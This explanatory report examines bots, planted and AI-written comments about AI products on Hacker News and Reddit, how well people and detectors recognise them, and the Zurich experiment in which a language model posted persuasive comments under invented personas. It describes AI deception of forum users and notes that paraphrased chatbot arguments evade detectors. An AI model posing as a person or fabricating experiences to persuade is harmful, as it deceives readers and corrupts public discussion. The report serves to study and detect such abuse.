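# Bots, planted comments and bias in online discussion of AI products

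## What can be wrong with a comment about an AI product

People often read users' comments on forums to find out whether an AI product is any good. Two of the best-known forums for discussing software are Hacker News, a technology news site owned by the startup investor Y Combinator, and Reddit, which hosts thousands of topical communities called subreddits. People comment on both under pseudonyms. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, write some of the comments. Some comments serve a company that the commenter does not mention. Others are sincere but come from people whose experience or enthusiasm differs from that of the wider public.

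### Altman's post about Codex

On 8 September 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted on X about a strange experience with a Reddit thread. The thread was on r/ClaudeCode, a subreddit for users of Claude Code, the coding agent of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, but the people in it were raving about Codex, OpenAI's own agent. So many wrote about switching that Altman wondered whether it could be real, according to heise online's *Sam Altman*. "I assume it's all fake/bots," Altman wrote, as quoted by Lake (2025) in *Sam Altman says people are starting to talk like AI*. In the same sentence Altman added that Codex was growing strongly and that the trend was real.

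Altman then listed possible reasons for the impression. Real people have picked up quirks of LLM prose. People who spend a great deal of time online grow more alike, so their opinions change in step. Hype about AI swings between "it's so over" and "we're so back". Social platforms push for engagement, and some pay creators who attract it. Altman said that other companies had "astroturfed" OpenAI, meaning that they had disguised organised promotion as spontaneous opinion, and that this had left him "extra sensitive". He also thought that there were "probably some bots". The result, he said, was that AI discussion on Twitter and Reddit felt fake in a way it had not a year or two before.

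Most of Altman's list explains why honest comments might look dishonest. Real people borrow phrasing, follow the crowd, get caught up in hype and chase engagement as bots do. Astroturfing is the most serious allegation on the list and the least supported, since Altman named no company and gave no example. OpenAI could tell from its private usage figures that many people were taking up Codex, but not whether a particular commenter was one of them or whether anyone had arranged the praise, since companies can plant comments even about a product that is doing well.

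Altman also had interests in the matter. The post advertised Codex, as Gizmodo noted. Altman was also a large shareholder in Reddit, and a reputation for fakery would hurt that investment. Robison (2024), in *Sam Altman is set to be one of the biggest winners*, put his stake at 8.7% before the company's stock market listing, the third largest, and Fortune (2024) valued it at about $1.4 billion in October 2024. He could also benefit from concern about bots, because another of his companies sells the Orb, a device that scans a person's iris to confirm that an account holder is human. Semafor reported in June 2025 that Reddit was considering using it. According to heise online, some people who replied on X suspected that Altman wanted publicity for a social network he was planning. None of this shows that the post was insincere.

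### Four questions inside "is it a bot?"

The word "bot" in Altman's post, and in thousands of accusations like it, conflates four questions whose answers vary independently: who wrote the words, who or what posted them, who paid, and whether the view is typical.

An AI-written comment is one that a language model wrote, regardless of who posted it or what that person believes. An AI-edited comment is one that a person drafted and a language model reworded. Neither term implies bad faith. In about June 2026, Daniel Gackle, who moderates Hacker News as dang, explained why the site had classed several of one user's posts as generated. Gackle said that in most similar cases he had traced, the user had run the text through something like a grammar checker, didn't think of that as AI editing, and didn't realise that the tool left signs of an LLM in the text. In such cases a person held the opinion,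 drafted the comment, posted it and earned nothing from it, but the comment still broke the rules, because Hacker News' *Guidelines* forbid both generated and AI-edited comments.

A bot account is an account that a program runs without a person approving each post. Someone who pastes ChatGPT's answer into a reply box is posting an AI-written comment, but not from a bot account. Many bot accounts deceive nobody. In 2025, dang wrote that Hacker News makes one exception to its ban on bots, for an account called whoishiring, which opens the monthly thread of job advertisements. Reddit has far more bots. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) reports that AutoModerator, Reddit's official moderation program, has commented more than 600 million times since 2015. It also sorts 3,389 other bots into 18 types, from moderation helpers to accounts that chat about games.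 Reddit's developers have an informal code, the "Bottiquette", that asks them to put "bot" in the account's name, according to *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026).

The catalogue contains little information about disguised bots, however, because Sun and colleagues built it from accounts that Reddit users had rated "good bot" or "bad bot" at least ten times. They warn that covert accounts tend to disappear before collecting ten votes. Other accounts are run jointly by a person and a program, and researchers studying Twitter call these cyborgs.

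The third question is whose interest a comment serves. A planted comment is one that a person or a program posts for an undisclosed interest, such as a wage, a shareholding or a favour to a friend. *Hunting for Troll Comments in News Community Forums* (2019) drew on leaked documents from the reputation management business in Bulgaria, which contained 10,150 paid comments, 8,150 of them on news forums and the rest on Facebook. The researchers collected forum data from 2013 to 2015, years before language models could have written such comments. Paid people wrote them, so even perfect software for spotting AI text would not have flagged any of them. Altman's praise of Codex was also self-interested, but it was not planted, because everybody knew whose interest it served.

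A planted comment may even be sincere. Much of the abuse dang described in 2021 was small and rather lame, with startup founders getting friends to upvote a blog post or leave encouraging comments under it. Some of those friends presumably liked the product.

Planted comments often come from sockpuppets, which are false identities whose operators already have another identity or a hidden employer. A pseudonym alone is not a sockpuppet, and the Hacker News guidelines allow throwaway accounts for sensitive information. Sockpuppets can serve purposes other than advertising. For a research experiment on Reddit, University of Zurich researchers had a language model write persuasive comments under false identities. Willison quotes the prompt, which let the model "make up a persona" and share details of past experiences that nobody had had.

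The last problem is that a comment may not be typical. It can be a person's own words, posted from their only account with no sponsor, and still mislead a reader about what most users think. In July 2025 a Hacker News user asked whether AI-propaganda bots had flooded the site, in a thread that frontpage, a copy of the site, preserves. One person who replied denied being a bot and claimed to be "totally an uncritical enthusiastic optimistic fan of AI/LLM". If that is true, this is the kind of commenter the questioner had taken for a bot. People decide for themselves whether to comment, and the resulting distortion, called self-selection, can't be detected by inspecting a single comment or account. Detecting it requires comparing the people who commented with those who didn't.

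### How Hacker News and Reddit work

On Hacker News, users submit links or questions and other users vote them up. According to Hacker News' *FAQ*, the basic ranking divides a story's points by a power of its age, so newer items need fewer points to rank high, and comments within a thread follow the same formula. User flags, anti-abuse software, software that demotes overheated discussions, weights on particular accounts or sites, and moderators also affect an item's rank. A user's karma is roughly the upvotes on that user's posts minus the downvotes. Karma does not raise the rank of later posts, but it lets users flag and downvote comments. A 2024 copy of Wikipedia's *Hacker News* gives the thresholds as 30 points for flagging and 501 for downvoting.

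Hacker News shows the names of new accounts in green and fades comments with net downvotes. Flags, software or a moderator can kill a post, which hides it from readers unless they turn on a setting called "showdead". Users with enough karma can vouch for a dead post to bring it back. Y Combinator funds the small staff that moderates the whole site, and it also invests in startups that the site's users discuss. According to the FAQ, the moderators are editorially independent and moderate less when a Y Combinator company is the topic.

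On Reddit, by contrast, volunteers moderate each subreddit under its own rules, often using AutoModerator for the routine ones, while company employees police the whole platform. New users can upvote and downvote immediately. *Trending / Hot / Best Sorting algorithm*, from the rival forum software Lemmy, criticizes Reddit's ranking for ignoring the age of a thread, which gives early comments an overwhelming advantage. If that is right, a sponsor who comments early needs fewer accounts to promote a comment than one who comments late.

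An account can also earn Reddit karma on one topic and use it on another. For *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025), researchers set up five openly labelled bot accounts and built up their karma by chatting in gaming communities such as r/HadesTheGame before using them in arguments about climate change. Somebody promoting an AI product could do the same without labelling the accounts as bots. A high score is evidence that people once liked something the account posted, possibly on an unrelated topic.

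On Hacker News, anyone can read an account's past comments, karma and starting date, but only the staff can see who voted for what, who flagged what and how an account reaches the site. *How Hacker News stays interesting* (Fisher, 2019) describes an essay on family conspiracy theories that dropped suddenly from the top of the front page to 26th place. The writer first suspected a conspiracy, but the moderators, asked by email, attributed the drop to a moderator's penalty, the overheated-discussion software and flags from users. In early 2026 dang used this access to review every account that had flagged one contentious thread, and found about half a dozen that seemed to flag for purely political reasons, a small fraction of the total.

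Reddit's published figures include about 25,000 spam posts and comments that its updated AI systems stop each day (Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*). These figures cover only spam that Reddit recognised, so they leave out planted comments that it failed to detect. Outsiders can also see less of the site than before, because in August 2026 Reddit was restricting access for people who do not log in (Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit expands test of moderation tools*).

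### Two readings of the same threads

Many regular users believe that bots and industry plants have flooded the forums. The user who asked about propaganda bots in July 2025 had noticed newer accounts praising AI tools uncritically in almost every thread on AI coding. In March 2026 overgard, in *Ask HN*, pointed to a brand-new account whose name ended in "cc" and whose short post about enjoying coding at 60 thanks to Claude Code had drawn about 800 points. Another user observed that the poster never joined the discussion. marginalia.nu's *New accounts on HN 10x more likely to use EM-dashes* (2026) compared about 700 comments from new accounts with about 700 recent comments in general, and found em-dashes, arrows and similar symbols in 17.47% of the new accounts' comments and 1.83% of the general sample.

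Companies also have a motive to plant comments. Reddit is among the sources that AI chatbots cite most often, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026), so a planted comment can reach people who never open the forum. Moderators of a biohacking subreddit told 404 Media that sellers of peptides and hormone therapy were already spamming it to influence chatbots' answers (*Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*). AI companies have at least as much to gain from favourable comments, and they have better tools for producing them.

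The opposing view is that most suspected commenters are ordinary people, and that the suspicion does more damage than the abuse itself. The moderator dang made this case most fully in 2023, proposing that everyone has a "shill threshold", a distance of opinion beyond which the other person no longer seems honest. Since that distance depends on the observer, a large and varied forum will always produce accusations, even without any abuse. Dang estimated that this bias accounts for well over 99% of them. Staff do look into complaints, and in 2021 dang compared the work to digging up a garden for surveillance devices and finding only dirt, roots and worms. The accused accounts turned out to have years of remarks about programming languages or a favourite diner, and their private voting records looked as ordinary as their public comments. *That's AI Slop, You Bot!* (2026), a study of accusations,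 gives this view some support with its finding that features of language do not reliably separate AI prose from human prose.

*AI Paranoia* describes a blogger's attempt to find out how many comments in one Hacker News thread were written by AI. The blogger's post, a lament about no longer thinking hard, had drawn almost 600 comments, of which perhaps 10% to 30% felt machine-made. Those calling AI a helpful tool seemed the most suspicious. Four friends with differing opinions of AI and three language models rated the comments. The blogger had expected the proportion of AI comments to be at least five times as high in the "helpful tool" group, but found it was about twice as high. The blogger concluded that they had been "paranoid all along", which is harsher than the result deserves. A doubling might mean something, but nobody can tell because the blogger withheld the data.

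The moderators' testimony carries weight because only they have seen the votes and access logs, but it has gaps. Accusations, dang argued, read the same whether the accused account's public history refutes them or leaves the question open. That is a good reason to give an accusation little weight, but it doesn't show how much manipulation goes undetected, and dang concedes that a clever enough manipulator would leave no trace in the data. The garden comparison also dates from 2021, when a person needed years to write a plausible history of small human remarks. A program can now write such remarks in minutes, though it can't backdate them on a new account.

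Separating the four questions resolves much of the disagreement. The moderator's 2021 and 2023 statements are about paid shills and foreign agents, while the 2026 statement that the site was ["getting inundated"](dang) with generated text is about who writes the words.

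## Whether a reader can recognise an AI-written comment

Readers who think a language model wrote a comment often reply to say so. Jason Miklian and John Katsos studied these accusations in *That's AI Slop, You Bot!*, posted in June 2026, using 25 million Hacker News and Reddit comments from 2023 to 2026. They had a language model judge a sample of 7,500 accusations, and they sorted 300 confirmed accusations by what the accuser was doing, such as mocking the other person, policing who belongs on the forum or protesting about AI more generally.

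The share of accusations containing a pejorative label rose more than tenfold on both sites, and "AI slop" and its variants now make up 94% of those labels. This is a change in tone and doesn't mean accusations became ten times as common. Part of the rise may just be a new insult catching on. As a placebo, Miklian and Katsos also tracked older words for fakery, such as "shill" and "astroturf". Use of these words would also have risen if users had simply become more distrustful of each other, but it stayed flat. The new hostility is towards prose that seems machine-made, while accusations of paid promotion are about as common as before.

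### What accusers respond to

AI prose differs statistically from human prose in several features. Miklian and Katsos tested whether accusers respond to those features by comparing comments that had been accused of being AI-written with similar comments that had not. The features did not predict which comments drew an accusation. Miklian and Katsos conclude that accusers are mostly enforcing a norm about authenticity and showing which group they belong to.

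The test covered only features of prose, but accusers may rely on other signs, such as a reply that misses the point, an implausible life story or an account that posts every few minutes. The authorship of the accused comments is also uncertain. Miklian and Katsos treat them as human text, but a model told to write casually leaves fewer of the usual marks of AI writing, so an accusation could be correct even when the test finds few of them. Finally, the data contain only public accusations, so they omit readers who recognise AI text and scroll past it.

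Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, examined 863 low-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that some reviewers used "AI-generated" as shorthand for shallow or formulaic writing, rather than as a literal claim about authorship. Reviewers suspected AI authorship in 35% of the critical reviews of books about generative AI and in less than 6% of those in every other category. Reading about AI may make people more likely to suspect it, or these books, many of them self-published, may really contain more AI text. Threads about AI products could attract extra accusations for either reason.

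Some people face repeated accusations of using AI. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* describes a Reddit user named Campbell who had defended herself against such accusations roughly a dozen times in five months. The first accusation came in reply to a comment in which she was trying to help someone.

### How accurate readers are

In experiments, researchers know who wrote each text, so they can measure accuracy directly. *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,095 people each read two discussion threads, each with an opening post and five replies, and selected every reply they thought a bot had written. Participants correctly identified whether a bot or a person had written a reply 42% of the time, below the 50% expected from tossing a coin. An earlier experiment in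 which people could talk to the bots had produced the same figure. The human replies may partly explain the low score, because the researchers assigned personas to the human writers as well as the bots, and people playing a part may sound less natural than people giving their own opinions.

In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed participants a real Reddit conversation beside an AI-generated one with the same topic, length and structure, and asked which was the human one. The 203 people who passed the attention checks were right in 61% of 1,205 choices. They were right more often when OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the AI conversation (66%) than when Meta's Llama 3 70B did (56%). Thread length had no significant overall effect, although the researchers had expected longer threads to be easier. Accuracy was highest for threads of eight comments and close to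 chance for threads of 16, perhaps because people lost concentration.

Asked how they told the conversations apart, the 58 participants who were right at least 80% of the time mostly mentioned style. Almost half said that the AI conversations lacked sarcasm, irony or humour. Others found them too formal, too polite or too ready to agree. Forum readers have less help than these participants did, because they don't see a human thread next to each suspicious one. Bouleimen and colleagues also only told the models to behave like Reddit users, and a more careful prompt might have removed some of these signs.

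Results for other kinds of text are similar. Dibia cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged short self-descriptions with an accuracy of 50% to 52%, and another study in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports that 1,054 people could not tell AI-written news fragments from human ones, but the study is weak evidence because about 98% of the fragments were machine-written, which left very few human ones for comparison. It also reports only 2,318 judgments, although there should be more than 5,000 if each participant judged at least five fragments, as the paper states. The study also found that accuracy declined after about 30 fragments, as participants increasingly defaulted to "fake". If that finding holds up, someone reading a thread of several hundred comments would have the same problem.

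People are better at recognising AI-written text when the writer hasn't tried to disguise it. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters read answers from paid survey respondents and suspected that 17.9% of them were AI-written. Their verdicts mostly matched a set of separate checks, although the checks flagged 11 people whom the raters had passed, and the raters suspected six whom the checks had not flagged. The paper attributes the raters' success to how little effort respondents made to disguise their AI use. Someone who casually pastes a chatbot's answer into Reddit makes similarly little effort, but a company planting comments has good reason to be more careful.

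### Whether frequent users of AI do better

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found that some people are very good at recognising AI text. They paid nine freelancers to read articles of fewer than 1,000 words, half from American publications such as the Associated Press and half from a language model given the same headlines. In the first batch of 60, four people who rarely or never used language models for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones. This was barely better than guessing, yet they rated their certainty at 4 out of 5 on average. Five people who often used language models for writing flagged 93% of the AI articles and only 3% to 4% of the human ones. Over five batches, the majority vote of these five was wrong about one of 300 articles, matching the best detection software the researchers tried.

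The inexperienced readers treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. The experienced readers knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", and that people make more grammatical mistakes than models do. They also noticed formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic endings.

A self-described expert on a forum may be less reliable than these results suggest. The researchers tested only five experts and didn't choose them at random. After one of the original recruits did nearly perfectly, they hired four more people with similar backgrounds. The experts' accuracy also varied widely. When the researchers told OpenAI's o1-pro to write in a more human way, one expert caught none of its articles and another wrongly flagged 23% of the human ones. Russell and colleagues also make no claim about social media posts, and a 50-word comment contains much less evidence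 than an article. Heavy users of AI are common on Hacker News, so some of the people making accusations there may have this skill, but the matched test provides no evidence that accusers in general do.

### A community that practises

Members of r/RealOrAI, a subreddit with thousands of submissions, post photos, videos, drawings and sound clips for others to judge whether AI made them. The subreddit doesn't cover text, but it shows what happens when a crowd practises detection and gets feedback. Some submitters know the answer and post the item as a challenge. They send the answer privately to a moderation bot, and it stays hidden for 12 hours while people comment.

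Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, compared the community's verdict with the correct answer for 285 of these challenges. The community was right 72.3% of the time, while always answering "real" would have scored 58%. It identified 95 of the 119 AI items (80%) but also called 55 of the 166 real items AI (33%).

Members also grew more suspicious over the year. The odds that they would call a real item AI rose by about 16% a month. They seem to have become better at catching AI items at a similar pace, so their overall accuracy didn't change significantly. This would be expected if members were becoming more likely to answer "AI" regardless of the item. Elmas also found that people seldom used the best kind of evidence, which is where an item came from. About 70% of the comments that gave a reason relied on how the item looked or sounded,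 while 4% tried to trace its source.

### The covert experiment on r/changemyview

Participants in laboratory studies know to look for AI text, but the University of Zurich researchers who posted AI-written comments on Reddit's r/changemyview under false identities did not warn readers. The subreddit has almost four million members, who state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who is persuaded awards the commenter a "delta".

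The experiment ran for four months, from November 2024 to March 2025. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft paper by the team, describes the method. For each post, a language model wrote 16 possible replies and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content, and a semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. Some replies drew only on the post, while others also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a separate model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. A third set came from a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained on comments that had won deltas.

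Sources differ on the number of comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that the archive released by the subreddit's moderators contains 1,532 comments from 33 accounts, though it also gives the number of accounts as 34. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users* gives 1,783 comments.

According to the Zurich team's draft, users of the subreddit "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. Some readers may have been suspicious and kept quiet, but the accounts collected more than 10,000 points of comment karma. Readers could have noticed the comments' length (a median of 226 words) or the identity that the model claimed for itself in 43% of them. Jaidka and Ahmed found that the AI comments differed from human counter-arguments on every dimension they compared. For example, the AI comments relied more on outside sources and were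 more adversarial. As in the matched test, readers didn't pick out the AI comments despite differences that researchers could measure.

Reddit itself had more success. A spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded* reports that Reddit removed 21 of the 34. Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, wrote that the company hadn't known about the experiment. Both can be true, since staff can ban an account as inauthentic without finding out who runs it.

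The researchers measured persuasion by the share of comments that earned a delta. It was 18% for the personalised replies, 17% for those based on the post alone and 9% for those from the specially trained model, against 3% for human commenters. These figures probably overstate the AI's advantage, because the team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, discarding posts that were later deleted. The Decoder's totals, which include 137 deltas, give a rate of about 8%. The software developer Simon Willison raised a more basic objection in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025). He pointed out that the model could invent a personal history to suit each argument, so the experiment may have shown only that debaters who make things up beat those who don't.

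The moderators objected that the researchers had manipulated people without asking them or the subreddit, which bans AI-generated comments. The accounts had posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. The researchers' prompt for guessing users' characteristics also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

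The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had reviewed every comment, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The university's ethics committee had advised them to follow the platform's rules and inform participants as far as possible, but its advice wasn't binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended the project, telling the moderators that it yielded important insights at minimal risk. After Reddit threatened legal action, the team apologised more fully and decided not to publish.

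### Em dashes and borrowed phrasing

The best-known supposed sign of AI writing is the em dash, the long dash that ChatGPT uses often, but many people used it before ChatGPT existed. *Hacker News em dash user leaderboard pre-ChatGPT*, by tkgally, ranks users by how many of their posts before 30 November 2022, the day of ChatGPT's release, contained one. The moderator dang came second. Another user counted 516 accounts that had posted more than 100 comments by then and used em dashes in over a tenth of them.

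In the same thread, a user called Symbiote calculated what percentage of Hacker News comments contained an em dash each year. It was 0.5% in 2010, 0.9% in both 2022 and 2023, 1.0% in 2024 and 1.4% in the part of 2025 that the data covered. Some of the earlier growth had nothing to do with AI. The share rose from 0.6% in 2017 to 0.8% in 2018, and commenters linked the rise to a September 2017 iPhone update that automatically turned two hyphens into an em dash. Microsoft Word makes a similar substitution, and Mac users can type the character with a keyboard shortcut.

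If the 2023 rate had continued, about 19,400 of the 2.2 million comments in the 2025 data would have contained an em dash, but 30,608 did. So even if AI wrote all the extra comments, nearly two-thirds of the comments with em dashes were the kind people were already writing. This rough estimate assumes that people's own habits didn't change. It also averages over the whole site, and em dashes are far more common among new accounts. For a long-standing user, the obvious comparison is with their own comments from before ChatGPT.

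Even that evidence doesn't convince everyone. One early Bitcoin developer in the thread had set up a keyboard for special characters in about 2008. He wrote that someone had compiled a long list of his Reddit comments containing em dashes as proof that ChatGPT wrote them, even though many of the comments dated from 2010.

People's writing habits have probably changed as well. Altman suggested that real people have picked up quirks of AI prose, and *A Penny for Your Prompts* cites work indicating that human writing may be starting to resemble the output of language models. A few Hacker News users say they now use em dashes more often on purpose, one of them "mostly just to mess with people". Another, who works in AI, has started writing more briefly, perhaps in reaction to the wordiness of chatbots. Anyone can also tell a chatbot to leave out the dashes. Signs that worked in 2023 are therefore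 becoming less reliable, because readers mistake more human comments for AI and miss more AI comments that lack the obvious signs.

### How likely a suspicion is to be right

The chance that a suspected comment is AI-written depends on three numbers. The base rate, b, is the share of all comments that are AI-written. The true positive rate, t, is the share of AI-written comments that a reader suspects. The false positive rate, f, is the share of human-written comments that the reader suspects.

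Suppose that 5% of comments are AI-written, and that a reader suspects 60% of the AI-written ones and 30% of the human ones. These are made-up figures, but they describe somebody with real, if modest, ability. Out of 1,000 comments, 50 are AI-written and the reader suspects 30 of them. The other 950 are human, and the reader suspects 285 of those. That makes 315 suspected comments, of which 30 are AI-written, or about 9.5%. The reader is wrong about nine times out of ten. In general:

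chance that a suspected comment is AI-written = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

The reader's suspicion still raises the chance that a comment is AI-written from 5% to 9.5%. If the reader finds nothing suspicious, the chance falls to about 3%, but 20 of the 50 AI-written comments are in this group.

The table applies the formula to error rates from the studies above. Those studies tested articles and images, so the results are only a guide to how much readers' skill and the base rate matter. Readers of short comments may well do worse.

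| Who is judging | True positive rate | False positive rate | Chance of being right at a 5% base rate | At 20% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced readers of articles (Russell and colleagues) | 57% | 52% | 5% | 22% | 52% |
| Made-up reader above | 60% | 30% | 9.5% | 33% | 67% |
| r/RealOrAI members judging media (Elmas) | 80% | 33% | 11% | 38% | 71% |
| Frequent AI users reading articles (Russell and colleagues) | 93% | 4% | 55% | 85% | 96% |

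If 5% of comments were AI-written, even the frequent AI users would be wrong in nearly half of their accusations. Human comments would far outnumber AI ones, so the false positive rate matters most. Members of r/RealOrAI catch far more fakes than the made-up reader does, but their suspicions are barely more likely to be right because they also suspect a third of the real items.

Public accusers accuse only a tiny fraction of comments, but that alone doesn't make them more reliable, because the result depends on the ratio of t to f. A reader who accuses 6% of AI-written comments and 3% of human ones is also right in 9.5% of accusations. Accusing fewer comments helps only if it cuts false accusations proportionally more than correct ones, and the matched test gives little reason to think that it does. Agreement among several accusers would be better evidence if each had reached the conclusion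 independently, but in a thread they can read one another's replies.

Some evidence is much stronger than a feeling about style. Dibia found a few books where several reviewers had independently pointed to something concrete, such as an author who didn't exist or pages of pasted ChatGPT responses. The equivalent in a comment would be a stray line addressed to the person who prompted the chatbot. Suppose that 2% of AI-written comments contained such a line and only one human comment in 10,000 did, perhaps as a joke. If 5% of all comments were AI-written, a comment with such a line would have a 91% chance of being AI-written, but a reader who relied only on these lines would miss 98% of the AI-written comments.

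## What AI-text detectors measure, and how they do on short comments

Most readers are little better than chance at recognising AI-written comments, so some people use AI-text detectors, programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a text. They use only the wording, not who posted it or when. Most detectors are either statistical, measuring how predictable the words are to a language model, or trained classifiers, which learn the difference between human and AI writing from many examples of each.

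### Statistical detectors

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picking one. A detector can use the same probabilities to test a finished text. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Fast-DetectGPT* that a model, having learned from the pooled writing of many people, tends towards the words that are most likely in general, whereas a person chooses words to express a particular meaning.

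Predictability alone is a poor test, because some sentences are predictable whoever writes them. Fast-DetectGPT therefore compares the words in the text with the alternatives that the model rates as possible at the same points:

d = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

Here x is the text, and log p(x) is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives each word, given the words before it. Replacing every word with a random draw from the model's predictions would give a different sum each time. The average of those sums is μ, and σ is their standard deviation, which measures how much they vary. The score d is the number of standard deviations by which log p(x) exceeds μ, so it shows how much more probable the real words are than typical alternatives.

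*Glimpse* (2024), which adapts the method to proprietary models, gives an example of a model predicting the next word. After "President", the model gives "Joe" a probability of 0.37, "Biden" 0.24 and "Donald" 0.11. Suppose that 28 other words each have a probability of 0.01. The average log probability, weighting each word by its probability, is then −2.24, and the standard deviation is 1.52. "Joe" has a log probability of −0.99, so it scores (−0.99 + 2.24) / 1.52, or 0.82. "Biden" scores 0.54, "Donald" 0.02 and each of the rare words −1.56. A person could easily have written "Joe", so one word is almost no evidence, but a long run of such choices is suspicious.

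In Bao and colleagues' tests, AI passages typically scored around 3 and human ones around 0. Whoever runs the detector chooses the cut-off score above which it flags a text. A lower cut-off catches more AI text but also wrongly flags more human text. With short stories, a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of the human ones caught 87% of those by the 2023 version of ChatGPT, and one that wrongly flagged 10% caught 98%. OpenAI didn't publish ChatGPT's probabilities, so the researchers used smaller, openly available models as stand-ins.

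### Trained classifiers

The companies behind the commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram each train a neural network on large collections of human and AI text. Pangram's developers pair each human text with an AI text written to match it, for example a person's two-star review of a kettle with an AI's two-star review of a kettle. Because the topics match, the network has to learn differences in the writing itself.

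*EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) extended this method to AI-edited text. Three of its four authors worked for Pangram. The researchers took human reviews, news articles, stories and educational pages from before the spread of language models, and had three models edit them under instructions such as "Fix any mistakes" or "Make it more descriptive". To measure how much each edit changed the text, they used software to turn the original and the edited version into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then subtracted the similarity of the two lists from 1. An unchanged text scores 0, and the score rises with heavier editing. Texts that scored below 0.03, such as those with only a corrected typo, counted as human writing. The researchers then trained a language model to predict this score from the edited version alone.

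EditLens scores a comment without the original draft, which forum readers don't have either. Its score, from 0 to 1, is a guess based on style about how much a model changed the text. A single score also doesn't show what kind of editing took place. *MixDetect* (2026) defines the amount of AI editing as its scope multiplied by its intensity, so light changes to 80% of a comment (0.8 × 0.25) and a complete rewrite of 20% of it (0.2 × 1) would both score 0.2.

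### Why length matters

Suppose each word of an AI-written text shifts the evidence towards "AI" by 0.25 standard deviations, and the words are independent. Over n words, these shifts add up to 0.25n. Random variation grows only with √n, because high and low values partly cancel out. The gap between typical AI text and typical human text is therefore 0.25n / √n = 0.25√n standard deviations.

In this example, the average scores of human and AI texts are 1.25 standard deviations apart at 25 words, 2.5 at 100 words and 5 at 400. If the scores follow a bell curve, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts would catch about 14% of AI texts at 25 words, 57% at 100 words and more than 99% at 400. A detector that catches almost all AI-written essays can therefore miss most AI-written one-line comments.

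Real text only approximates this. Neighbouring words are not independent ("Biden" is nearly certain after "President Joe"), so 400 words contain fewer than 400 separate pieces of evidence. The signal also varies between models and topics. If a new model's signal is half as strong, a detector needs four times as many words to do equally well. By the same arithmetic, sixteen 25-word comments from one account contain as much evidence as one 400-word text, if AI wrote either all of them or none.

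### Tests on short and informal text

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors on texts of 1 to 500 words. Binoculars, a statistical detector that combines the predictions of two language models, caught 61.6% of the AI texts of 1 to 10 words and wrongly flagged 35% of the human ones. At 11 to 50 words it caught 96.6% but still wrongly flagged 17.9%, and above 50 words it was close to perfect. Pangram's version 3 made no mistakes above 50 words, and its scores separated AI from human text even at the shortest lengths, though by a smaller margin. The test used only 20 AI and 20 human texts at each length, so these rates are rough.

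Reddit comments were harder to classify in a larger test by Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*. They took 300 Reddit posts from before ChatGPT and had four language models write a matching post and a reply for each. They reported the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random AI text higher than a random human one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.875 to 0.966 on posts, depending on the model. On comments it scored 0.794 for GPT-4o and 0.552 to 0.664 for the other three models. Binoculars did better on comments, with 0.939 for GPT-4o and 0.850 for Claude Sonnet 4, but fell to 0.698 for GLM-5.2, the newest of the four.

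Length can't be the whole reason, because Ibrahim and Zaki excluded anything under 200 characters, or roughly 35 words. A model replying to a specific post may write more like the people in that thread. The study also computed Fast-DetectGPT's scores with a small language model from 2021, whose predictions may be a poor guide to what a 2026 model would write.

Commercial classifiers do much better in independent tests, but mostly on longer texts. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts from a public benchmark and 200 texts by recent models, including Reddit posts, and neither detector made an error. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked Pangram first of seven detectors with an accuracy score of 0.982, ahead of GPTZero with 0.909. A third commercial product, Originality.ai, caught more AI text than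 others but also flagged more human text. *Frontier models need only one text* (November 2026) reported that Pangram 4.1 caught 96.7% of fully AI-written documents and flagged none of the fully human ones.

The same paper tested documents in which a person had written up an AI's ideas, and Pangram correctly classified 96% of them as human prose. So someone who asks a chatbot for arguments in favour of a product and puts them in their own words would usually pass as human.

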